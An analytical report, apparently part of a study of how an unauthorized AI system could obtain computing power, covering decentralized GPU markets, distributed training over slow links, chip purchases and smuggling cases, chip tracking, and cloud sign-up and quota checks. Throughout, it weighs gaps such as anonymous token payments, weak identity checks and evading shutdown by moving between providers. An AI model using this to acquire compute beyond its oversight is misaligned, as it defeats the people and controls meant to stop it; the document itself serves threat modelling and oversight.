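Render and Bittensor, the other two networks usually included in such comparisons, do not publish figures that fit the table. Render began by rendering 3D graphics, and Syndica combines Render's revenue with that of other networks. Bittensor is a collection of separate markets called subnets. D-Central's *Decentralized Compute & DePIN Networks* describes it as selling model output rather than GPU time, although some subnets rent out GPUs.

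Independent tests suggest that a listing does not guarantee a machine. For *Akash Network*, a SemiAnalysis review from about November 2025, Nanos, Nishball and Patel tried to rent one H200 and found no H100s or H200s available. They then asked for an RTX 4090, a gaming card, and gave up after several hours without a bid. Stock may have improved since. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), which Akash published, reports H100 bids of $2.04 to $3.16 on November 3. The average was $2.73, almost the same as the $2.74 that customers paid for completed neocloud rentals in mid-October. Customers still have to request access to the newer B200 and B300 on Akash.

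Some of this capacity also belongs to ordinary cloud companies. When SemiAnalysis rented two machines through GPU.net, another token-based marketplace, one was in a NexGen Cloud data center in Montreal and the other in a Sharon AI data center in Melbourne. Adding such listings to the neoclouds' own stock would count the same GPUs twice.

These networks together have, at a rough estimate, 5,000 to 20,000 data-center GPUs that a customer could actually use. Most of that estimate comes from Aethir's revenue and io.net's verified count, and the upper end allows for Render, Bittensor and smaller networks. Even 20,000 would be only about 0.13% of the 15 million H100 equivalents in the world at the start of 2026.

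### What the capacity could run

An H100 node works the same way whoever owns it. At Akash's average price, renting one would cost about $191,000 a year, and it could run roughly 11 copies of a trillion-parameter model. Running a thousand copies would take about 720 H100s, or 4% to 14% of the estimated total. These would have to come from several networks, because Akash had only 130 idle GPUs of all kinds in June.

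Gaming cards suit smaller models and are enough for many small, independent jobs, such as sorting documents or generating images. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on one RTX 4090, which has 24 GB. That card rents on Akash for $0.36 an hour, or about $3,200 a year. Akash has begun letting people connect such cards from home, which could add a lot of this kind of capacity (Akash, 2026).

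Running a large model across graphics cards in different homes would be very slow. Kimi K2 Thinking has 600 GB of weights, so it would need at least 26 RTX 4090s to hold them with some room for working memory. Each token would have to pass through all the cards in turn. At 50 milliseconds per connection, that would take 1.3 seconds per token, compared with a thirtieth of a second for an agent running at 30 tokens per second. The cards could work on many sessions at once, but each session would still be this slow.

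Fine-tuning with a small set of additional weights also fits on one or a few nodes. Training across many nodes is harder because most suppliers have no fast network between their machines. Nanos, Nishball and Patel write in *Clore* that suppliers on the Clore marketplace are hobbyists and small-scale miners, and that it lacks the networking and storage that cluster customers expect. Akash offers clusters with fast links at negotiated prices, but each cluster has to sit in one data center, so renting one is much like renting from a neocloud.

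### Training over slow links

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method in which machines exchange results once every several hundred steps instead of after every step. Between exchanges, each site trains its own full copy of the model on its own data. It then sends only the difference between its new weights and the shared starting point. The sites average these differences, update the shared model and start again. In tests with eight groups of machines and models of up to 400 million parameters, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

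The saving makes internet connections usable. Suppose the 1,000 H100s from the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model are split across 25 sites with 10-gigabit connections. The GPUs would spend 2% of their time computing if the sites exchanged data after every step, and 90% if they exchanged it after every 500 steps, or 35 minutes of training. With 1-gigabit connections, that share would fall to 48%, so practical systems also compress the data they send.

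In late 2024, Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralized training, used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens. The training used up to 14 eight-GPU nodes on three continents. The nodes exchanged compressed results every 100 steps and spent 83% of their time computing, or 96% when they were all in the United States. In March 2026, developers on a Bittensor subnet released Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. About 20 participants at a time, each with eight B200s, trained for 20 minutes between exchanges that took about 70 seconds, so they spent about 94% of their time computing.

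| Run | Parameters | Sites at one time | Share of time computing | Training FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | 83–96% | 6×10²² | 1/330 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 20 | 94% | 4.8×10²³ | 1/42 |

At $3 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, the compute would cost about $125,000 for INTELLECT-1 and about $1 million for Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but a thousandth of the amount estimated for Grok 4. The percentages in the table don't account for the fact that the same amount of data can produce a slightly worse model when sites train separately for longer or when there are more of them.

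Memory limits these methods more than the connections do. Every site has to hold 16 bytes per parameter, so an H100 node can train a model with at most 40 billion parameters, and a node of eight B200s can train one with about 90 billion. For a model with a trillion parameters, each site would need a connected cluster of about 25 H100 nodes. Adding single nodes shortens a training run but doesn't allow a larger model. Developers can move some of the data to slower memory or split a model between sites, but both make training less efficient.

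Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better because most of the work is running the model to generate attempts. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from May 2025, Prime Intellect, which specializes in decentralized training, had volunteers around the world generate attempts while a separate group of machines updated the weights. The company also had to check that the volunteers had run the right model, just as compute networks have to check that providers have the GPUs they claim. For INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model released that November, it went back to a connected cluster of 512 H200s, evidently because a cluster was more practical at that size.

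An unauthorized buyer could use these methods to improve a mid-sized model or train one from scratch. Matching GPT-4's training compute in 90 days would take about 6,400 H100s, which is nearly io.net's total daily count of verified, active GPUs of all types. The buyer would have to rent them from dozens or hundreds of suppliers and replace those that dropped out.

### Tokens and the customer's identity

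A seller learns something about a customer who pays by card, because a bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity. A token payment comes from a wallet, an account that software can create and that has no name attached. A network that takes only tokens and requires no other information can confirm that a customer has funds, but not who the customer is. This matters most for an AI system acting alone, which can control a wallet without having a bank account.

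Most public blockchains permanently store every token transfer, and many people buy their tokens on exchanges that must identify their customers by law. Investigators can sometimes trace a payment back to such an exchange, but usually only after the customer has used the compute.

Several operators learn more about their customers than the payment alone would reveal. Akash's managed service takes credit cards, and customers who want a reserved cluster have to ask for a quote. Nanos, Nishball and Patel found in *Aethir* that buyers on the Aethir network must fill out a form before they can purchase GPU time, which lets staff ask who they are and what they plan to run. Large orders, which an unauthorized buyer would need for training, are therefore the most likely to involve a conversation with staff, as they are at a neocloud.

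Responsibility is less clear when a network resells a cloud company's machines. The cloud company may know only that the marketplace is its customer, and the marketplace may identify the user only by a wallet address. Either company can still stop the job, but neither necessarily knows everything about the job and who is running it. Whether identity rules for cloud providers apply to both companies is a separate legal question.

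## Can a buyer purchase the chips instead of renting them?

Anyone can buy the chips if it is legal to sell to them. Buying an H100 node costs about as much as renting one for 16 months, and the buyer also has to house, power and repair it. The best evidence on whether sellers and governments can stop an unwanted buyer comes from China, where hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips have probably arrived in violation of US export rules. The smugglers had staff, companies and bank accounts, which an AI system acting alone would lack.

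### From Nvidia to the used market

Nvidia designs its GPUs, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* explains that server makers such as Super Micro build nodes by combining the GPUs with processors, memory, networking equipment and cooling. These companies sell large orders directly and many smaller ones through distributors and resellers. Nvidia also lists workstation cards on its own online marketplace. Owners can sell unneeded hardware, often through brokers, so a node may have several owners over its lifetime.

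Nvidia usually knows most about its largest customers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, cites a $120 million order large enough to require an on-site inspection by Nvidia's staff. A reseller that supplies a single node may know only the customer's company name, delivery address and bank account. Nvidia may never learn of a later sale on the used market.

Large customers also have an advantage when chips are scarce. The New Indian Express reports that they secure supplies through long-term agreements, while startups and smaller cloud companies have less bargaining power and may pay more.

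### What the hardware costs

A server with Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $600,000 outside China in autumn 2026, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. TechRadar calls the server a "rack" and doesn't say how many GPUs it has, but the price fits an eight-GPU node far better than one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

The best available figure for the price of an H100 server comes from a criminal case. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a purchase order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each. The order probably dates from around 2024, so a buyer today might pay a different price.

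Workstation cards have become much more expensive. The RTX PRO 6000 cost about $8,565 at launch in March 2025 and $13,250 in early 2026. By August 2026, Nvidia listed it at $16,000. The New Indian Express links the rise to strong demand and a shortage of memory chips, which the research firm TrendForce expects to last through 2027.

| Hardware | Price | GPU memory | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
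| Node with eight H100s | $281,000 | 640 GB | $440 |
| Node with eight B300s | $600,000 | 2,304 GB | $260 |
| One RTX PRO 6000 | $16,000 | 96 GB | $167 |

The price per gigabyte matters because memory is usually the main constraint on running a large model. Two RTX PRO 6000s cost $32,000 and could hold DeepSeek V4 Flash at 4 bits per parameter, with about 50 GB left for sessions. Eight of them cost $128,000, plus the price of a server, and have more memory than an H100 node. But their memory and the connections between them are slower, so they are better suited to inference than to training.

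### Space, power and people on site

A workstation with two of these cards draws about 1.5 kilowatts at full load and can run in a home or office. At CoreWeave's ratio of about 700 GPUs per megawatt, a node with eight data-center GPUs uses about 11 kilowatts around the clock, including its share of the cooling, which is as much as nine or ten average US homes. An H100 node also weighs around 130 kilograms, and its fans are too loud for most offices.

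Small owners often use colocation, where they sign a contract with a data center, ship their hardware there and arrange for someone to install it. One node running a model needs only an ordinary business connection, but a training cluster also needs its own switches, cables and network cards, and somebody who knows how to configure them.

GPUs, fans and power supplies also break. Many colocation operators will replace parts for an hourly fee, so an owner can arrange repairs remotely, but a person still has to do them. The operator's staff know where the machine is and can disconnect it, and police can seize it. By contrast, a copy on rented hardware can move to another provider if its owner has an account there.

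Core Scientific expects its tenants to pay $1.5 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, housing one node would cost about $17,000 a year, but a small customer would pay more, perhaps $25,000. Electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour adds $10,000, and $15,000 is a reasonable allowance for repairs, insurance and paid help. The total for a small customer is about $50,000 a year.

### When does buying become cheaper?

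The break-even time is how long an owner has to use the hardware before buying costs less than renting:

break-even time = purchase price ÷ (yearly rent − yearly running costs)

At $3 per H100-hour, a node rents for $210,000 a year. Buying one saves $160,000 a year after running costs, so the $281,000 purchase pays for itself in 21 months. The table also covers a B300 node at the two rental prices from late 2026, $7.19 and $10.85 per GPU-hour. Its running costs are higher, at $75,000 a year, because it uses more power.

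| Node | Yearly rent | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $3 an hour | $210,000 | 21 months |
| H100 at $2.35 an hour, the one-year contract price of March 2026 | $165,000 | 29 months |
| H100 at $3 an hour, needed half the time | $105,000 | 5 years |
| B300 at $7.19 an hour | $504,000 | 17 months |
| B300 at $10.85 an hour | $760,000 | 11 months |

How much the buyer uses the machine matters more than its price, because an owner pays for it even when it is idle, while an on-demand customer can stop renting. The ownership costs in the table also leave out any resale value. If the owner could sell the H100 node for half its price after a year, owning it for that year would cost about $191,000, less than the rent.

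For a buyer with little money, the upfront cost is the bigger problem. For the price of one H100 node, it could rent 16 nodes for a month. An AI system trying to multiply from its earnings would grow faster by renting, as long as providers accepted it. Buying makes more sense for a buyer that has savings and expects providers to close its accounts.

Larger purchases are harder to justify. Buying the 90 nodes needed to run a thousand copies of a large open model would cost about $25 million. Buying the 800 nodes needed for a training run the size of GPT-4's would cost $225 million before networking, compared with $42 million to rent them for the 90-day run.

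### How many chips have reached China illegally?

Since October 2022, the US has required a license to export advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips inside China is legal, so smugglers can supply a fairly open resale market. Smuggling can be very profitable. TechRadar reports that a B300 server sold for about $2.8 million in China in October 2026, more than four times the price elsewhere.

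Epoch AI combined two methods to estimate that 660,000 H100 equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time and a third of China's.

The first method adds up the chips that investigators or journalists say have gone missing, about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two disputed cases account for almost 90% of these chips. Epoch lowers the total to account for weak allegations and chips that may have ended up elsewhere, then raises it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gives 530,000. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that has been discovered, which Epoch puts at 25% but which could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. The second method multiplies the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gives 700,000.

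The think tank CNAS had earlier estimated that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). In the underlying report, CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these figures "patchy and likely unreliable".

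| Estimate | Period | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates overlap, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's 2024 figure, and Epoch based its second method largely on CNAS's model.

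Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, since countries often record the same trade differently.

Individual shipments are much harder to find in public records. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, at an average price of $30,000. These amounts are far smaller than Epoch's estimates, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the true volume.

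### What exposed the main smuggling schemes?

The US Department of Justice announced two of the largest US smuggling cases in *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* and *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* describes the largest case, which involves servers believed to come from Super Micro. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

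| Case | Alleged quantity | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, a company in Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | The company and its owner, Alan Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Servers believed to come from Super Micro | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it diverted in a few weeks of 2025 | A broker pleaded guilty in October 2026, a co-founder of Super Micro pleaded not guilty, and a sales manager is a fugitive |
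| Earthmade Computer, a company in California | More than $300 million of servers | Police arrested the owner, Greg Lui, in October 2026 |

Hao Global began buying chips in October 2024, and only about four months later, in February 2025, government agents stopped one of its shipments, containing 32 chips, in Atlanta. In a related case, an undercover agent visited a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and officers seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that about $50 million worth of chips still reached China.

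Hao Global had almost no assets but received more than $50 million in wire transfers from companies and people linked to China, according to prosecutors cited in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). They said the case led to the first conviction for diverting AI chips. Two other men charged in related cases had pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

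The Super Micro case took much longer. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, and prosecutors filed charges about 29 months later, in March 2026. The Commerce Department had already blocked shipments to the buyer by then. The evidence includes surveillance camera footage of preparations to mislead an inspector. Prosecutors also allege that the buyer could not have stored or used all the servers it ordered.

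In the Earthmade case, prosecutors relied on bank records, emails and a packing list. The company allegedly received more than $176 million through the scheme in 2024, so Lui's arrest came about two years after much of the trade. He has not been convicted.

Prison sentences can be short. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports a sentence of one year and one day in another California case. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting fines. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the office of the bill's sponsor said reports had identified at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each.

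These cases probably make discovery look faster than it usually is, because they leave out every scheme that investigators have yet to find.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the clearest example of a buyer whose large chip purchases remained suspect for years. By November 2025, it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 GPUs, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, which leaves about 50,000 unexplained.

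That gap doesn't prove smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying his company has "counted every one" of the GPUs that Megaspeed deployed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It rented much of its hardware to the Chinese company Alibaba, and Epoch notes that US rules at the time generally allowed Chinese customers to use chips abroad this way.

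The US inquiry began in 2024, after officials who monitor chip diversion noticed suspicious activity, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later. In April 2026, the owner of a Malaysian data center ended Megaspeed's contract and gave its 68.4 MW of capacity to another customer.

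The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List until November 23, 2026. US suppliers need a license to sell to listed companies, which the department usually refuses. The decision followed weeks of political pressure over press reports about ties between Huang and a former Megaspeed executive, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which the Chinese government denies. The department also listed six other companies, including a unit of Alibaba, which called its inclusion a mistake. As of late November, the Justice Department was investigating Megaspeed but had not charged it, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

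Chris McGuire, a former US official, argues that the listing omits a provision needed to cover chips made abroad, as most of Nvidia's are. In Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, the Commerce Department rejects this and says any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* largely agrees with the department, because a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made.

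The listing restricts new purchases, but Megaspeed keeps the GPUs it already has. Restrictions on hosting affect those GPUs directly, because they can't run without power. Malaysia said it would tell its data centers not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

### How far does the comparison with smuggling go?

Smuggling shows that buyers can acquire large numbers of chips against the wishes of the US government and, according to Nvidia, of the seller too. But the smugglers had resources that an AI system might lack. They set up companies, opened bank accounts, inspected hardware in person and hired people to move it. Some may also have had state support. Prosecutors allege that Lui sold servers to the Chinese government, although they did not say whether any government was involved in the Hao Global case. Smuggling is therefore a much better guide to what people could buy on an AI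 system's behalf than to what a system could buy alone.

In other ways, an unauthorized buyer would have an easier task than a smuggler. A smuggler has to get restricted goods across a border, and many of the investigations began with exports. Someone who buys a node in the US and runs it there needs no export license. The buyer could also purchase far fewer chips. Running a thousand copies of a large open model would take less than half of the roughly 1,800 GPUs that Epoch counts as reaching China through Hao Global. A purchase of a single node would be even harder to notice.

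The smugglers' customers also had the advantage of being able to run or resell the chips in a country where doing so was legal. An unauthorized AI system would have to keep its hardware running in places where the authorities might want to shut it down.

### Can anyone trace a chip after its sale?

Nvidia has developed software that can estimate a GPU's location. The owner installs it, and Nvidia's servers identify the GPU through attestation. The software measures how long messages take to travel between the GPU and the servers. Signals move through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. Real networks add delays, which makes the estimate less precise.

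Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips* reports that Nvidia planned to offer the location check first for Blackwell chips, which have better security features than the H100's generation. Nvidia also said its GPUs have no "kill switch", so the company could locate a chip but not turn it off.

The software, called Fleet Intelligence, was at first voluntary. Nvidia then reportedly required it for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that certain cloud providers outside the US would have to use it, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. Nvidia also plans to inspect hardware in person after delivery but has not said what happens to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict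 guidelines attached*. Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs, less than 1% of the AI chips that JPMorgan expected the industry to ship in 2026.

The Chip Security Act would require some form of verification for exported chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that chipmakers would also have to tell the government about credible signs of diversion. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for decades, so the act will probably become law, but it had not by early December.

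The bill doesn't require continuous tracking. The Commerce Department would have a year to choose a method, which could be a location signal, a statement from the company or a periodic inspection. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, and that a year is too long to wait. Nothing in the March text prevents the department from inspecting that way or choosing a method sooner.

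The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

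All these measures target chips that leave the US or end up in the wrong country. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule, which also restricts remote access, requires new licenses for chip exports to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. A location check can confirm that a GPU is still in the data center where its owner said it would be, but it can't show whether that owner is buying for an AI system.

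## What checks does a new cloud customer meet?

A new cloud customer usually has to show that it can receive messages and that its payment method works. Before renting many GPUs, it often also has to explain what they are for. The hyperscalers often set a new account's GPU quota at zero, so a customer can open an account within minutes and still be unable to rent a GPU. Most of these checks protect the provider against unpaid bills or help it ration scarce machines, and few establish who ultimately controls the account.

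A legitimate software company with five employees might want one H100 to test a model, then a full node, and finally about a hundred GPUs.

### Opening the account

AWS's *Sign up for Amazon (advanced)* describes the standard sign-up process at the largest hyperscaler. A new customer enters an email address and then a code that AWS sends to it. The customer then gives a name, address and phone number, adds a payment method, and enters a second code sent to the phone. AWS also asks whether the account is personal or business, and may show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated sign-ups. Activation usually takes minutes but can take up to 24 hours.

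The email code confirms that the customer can read the mailbox, which AWS later uses for account recovery. AWS says in its sign-up guide that it uses the phone number to verify identity and confirm who owns the account, while its *Amazon EC2 FAQs* say only that AWS may need to contact the customer. The phone code is better suited to confirming contact details than identity, because it shows that someone can answer the phone but not who that person is.

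The payment method provides stronger evidence because the bank checks the cardholder. On a newer sign-up route, AWS places a $1 hold on the customer's money for three to five days to verify the account and prevent fraud. On the standard route, the billing address must also match the one on file with the customer's bank. However, the holder of a company card may be any employee.

Google Cloud requires a card or another payment method even for its free trial, and places a hold of up to $1. It uses the payment details to verify the customer's identity and reduce fraud. The customer's payment profile includes a name, an address and, where the law requires it, a tax number. Google Cloud and AWS both adapt their checks to the country. Google sometimes verifies a bank account, and AWS asks customers in India for their card's security code and sometimes a one-time password from the bank.

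Microsoft Azure has similar checks. New customers generally need a phone number and a card, and Azure doesn't raise quotas for free accounts.

The newer AWS sign-up route, which was still in limited release in late 2026, lets customers sign in with an existing account from a company such as Google or GitHub. It comes with preset security settings and an optional monthly spending limit. Customers who sign up this way can't buy AWS Capacity Blocks, the prepaid clusters, until they activate the advanced features.

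### Why new accounts often start with no GPUs

Google's free trial comes with $300 of credit, but trial customers can't add GPUs to their machines or request a higher quota, and they may not mine cryptocurrency. Without these limits, the credit would cover about 27 hours on one H100 at Google's on-demand price, and anyone who could open many accounts would get a lot of free GPU time. Upgrading to a paid account removes the ban on GPUs, but the customer still needs a quota.

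AWS sets a separate quota for each type of machine in each region, counted in virtual CPUs (vCPUs), which are shares of the ordinary processors in each rented machine. AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for its European cloud, lists a default of five vCPUs for standard machines and zero for both main families of GPU machines. The FAQs instead list 128 vCPUs for each GPU family, which is still too few for the company's first full node, and warn that new accounts may start with less.

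| Stage | H100s | vCPUs needed at AWS | Cost per day at AWS's on-demand price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GPU | 1 | 16 | $165 |
| First node | 8 | 192 | $1,320 |
| First hundred | 104, in 13 nodes | 2,496 | $17,200 |

The last column shows why a provider would be cautious. On-demand customers normally pay after they have used the machines. If a new account could rent 13 nodes immediately, it could owe $17,200 after one day, and the provider's only evidence that it could pay would be a $1 hold. A low quota caps that loss. It also limits the damage if someone steals the password to an account that has never used GPUs.

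Quotas also help ration stock. Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* explains that they protect other customers from unforeseen spikes in use. A quota is only permission to rent, so a customer with enough quota may still find that a region has run out of machines. New Google accounts have a limit on total GPUs across all regions, and a customer also needs quota for the specific GPU model in the region where it wants to rent. For the H200 and newer data-center chips such as the B200, Google lists quotas only for committed or interruptible use, so a newcomer can't get these chips on ordinary on-demand terms, even with good credit.

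Both AWS and Google say that quotas can rise as a customer uses more of their services, which fits the idea that a record of paid bills earns trust. But a good record isn't always enough. In the Google forum post *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, miend complains of automatic refusals despite a long billing history. Google's sales staff reportedly said they couldn't help because the request was for a personal project, not an organization.

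### Asking for more

To raise its quota, the company picks a region and a type of machine and enters the number of vCPUs it wants. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, the request may then go to the support team. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* advises customers testing several kinds of GPU machine to list them in their project description and say whether the machines will run at the same time. A quota in one region doesn't carry over to another, so a company that finds no machines available in Virginia may have to apply again for Ohio.

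Approval typically takes between 15 minutes and 48 hours, according to AWS's *GPU instance quota assistant*, an AI prompt template for startups preparing a request. AWS approves small increases automatically and reviews large ones, according to an answer to *In general how receptive is Amazon to service quotas increase requests* on its community forum. The reviewer may ask about the customer's plans and refuse if they are unclear. The request for 2,496 vCPUs would therefore be the first point at which an employee is likely to look at the company's account.

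A reviewer can judge whether the plan makes sense for a company of that size. A request for thirteen nodes would be surprising from an account that has only hosted a small website. But the customer supplies most of the information, so reviewers are better at spotting implausible requests than at confirming who is behind a plausible one.

Google's forum has several complaints about much smaller requests:

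- In *Cloud Run GPU Quota Not Activated After 50+ Hours on Paid Account* (2026), a customer upgraded from the free trial in January 2026 and still had a quota of zero more than two days later. The customer wanted to use an L4, a much less powerful GPU than the H100.
- The developer in *Unable to increase GPU quota* wanted a single small GPU to fine-tune a Korean speech model and expected to spend $35 to $140 a month. Google's system rejected the request automatically.
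- In *A Student's Detailed 2-Day Journey*, a student with a paid account couldn't get one T4, an older and cheaper GPU, for a college project, even after verifying their identity.

People rarely post on a help forum when a request goes smoothly, so these cases don't show how often Google refuses. They do show that a working payment card and a verified identity don't guarantee even one GPU. The student's case is the most informative because it suggests that Google verifies identity and decides quota separately. Google could know who the student was and still prefer to keep its GPUs for other customers.

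### Paying for the first hundred

Renting 104 H100s on demand from AWS would cost about $515,000 for 30 days, which is more than most small companies can put on a card. A customer could instead prepay for a two-week Capacity Block, which would cost about $209,000 at AWS's October price. But the third-party site AWS Fundamentals lists a starting quota of zero for blocks of one type of H200 machine, so a new customer may need approval for these too. Although a cardholder can dispute a charge, prepayment removes most of the risk of an unpaid bill, so AWS probably has other reasons for this quota, such as rationing popular machines.

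The company could also ask for credit terms, often called net terms, which would let it pay an invoice some weeks after receiving it. AWS's *Compare sign-up options* says customers who need these terms should use the standard sign-up route. A provider that agrees is in effect lending the customer the price of the compute, so it typically wants a registered business with a record of paying its bills. It may also ask for financial statements or buy a report from a credit agency.

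Neoclouds often go straight to a contract for an order this large. At the March 2026 price for a one-year contract, 104 H100s would cost $2.1 million. The usual 25% prepayment would cover about $535,000, leaving the provider to rely on a five-person company for the other $1.6 million. The provider could ask for a larger deposit or a guarantee from an investor, or refuse the order.

A credit check reveals much more about a company than a phone verification code does, but the owners' identities matter little to a lender unless the owners guarantee the debt or their legal troubles could stop the company from paying. A customer that pays in full in advance may not need a credit check.

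### How the checks differ by type of provider

Patel and colleagues found in March 2025 that CoreWeave, a contract-based neocloud, rarely accepted short rentals, so the example company would probably have to look elsewhere for its first GPU. Self-service neoclouds, such as Lambda and Nebius, let customers rent single machines through a website, and many also negotiate contracts for larger clusters. Marketplaces vary the most because the operator and the hardware's owner may each set conditions.

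The table shows common practice for each type, and individual sellers may ask for more or less.

| Type of provider | Identity evidence | Payment accepted | Starting limit | Human contact | Checks after sign-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Email, phone, name, address and payment details, with extra steps in some countries | Card or bank account at first, invoices for approved companies | Often no GPUs | Rare for small orders, likely for large ones | When the customer asks for more quota or credit, or a payment fails |
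| Contract-based neocloud | Company details, an authorized signatory and often financial records | Bank transfer, usually with a deposit | The amount in the contract | Sales staff and engineers from the start | When the customer expands, renews or misses a payment |
| Self-service neocloud | Email and payment details, sometimes a phone number or company details | Card or prepaid balance, invoices for larger customers | From one GPU to a few nodes, if in stock | Usually only for clusters | When the customer orders a cluster or a payment fails |
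| Marketplace | From a simple registration to a form or identity check | Card, prepaid balance or cryptocurrency, depending on the operator | The customer's balance and the machines on offer | Little for single machines, more for clusters | Mainly whether the customer can keep paying |

A provider's staff don't always spend weeks getting to know a customer before filling a large order. In the buyers' market of early 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, the fastest neoclouds often took less than two days to go from the first conversation to a signed contract and a working cluster of 128 GPUs. Their customer checks could still have been careful, because a search of company records can take minutes.

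Competition gives providers a reason to keep checks short. Patel and colleagues rated GPU clouds on nine criteria that customers care about, including security, reliability and price, but not on how well a provider vets its other customers. A provider that adds an extra identity check may therefore lose impatient customers without gaining any others.

### Paying customers and controlling owners

Most checks after sign-up also concern payment. Google lists an expired or invalid payment method and the end of a free trial as common reasons for suspending a billing account. AWS continuously monitors each customer's usage, partly to raise the customer's limits. A company can change its owners or line of business without affecting its card or usage, and an ordinary payment check would not detect the change.

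The sign-up checks also do not show who or what operates the account from day to day. AWS offers a service that lets AI agents manage rented machines using credentials from the customer's account. This is a normal business use, and the account holder remains responsible for the bill. A verified customer's account can therefore be largely automated, with or without the customer's supervision.

The US Commerce Department has proposed requiring cloud companies to collect more information about foreign customers. It says many American providers and their foreign resellers already collect what the proposal calls for. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that reviewed the proposal, suggests this may be "a pious hope" because the requirements are so extensive.

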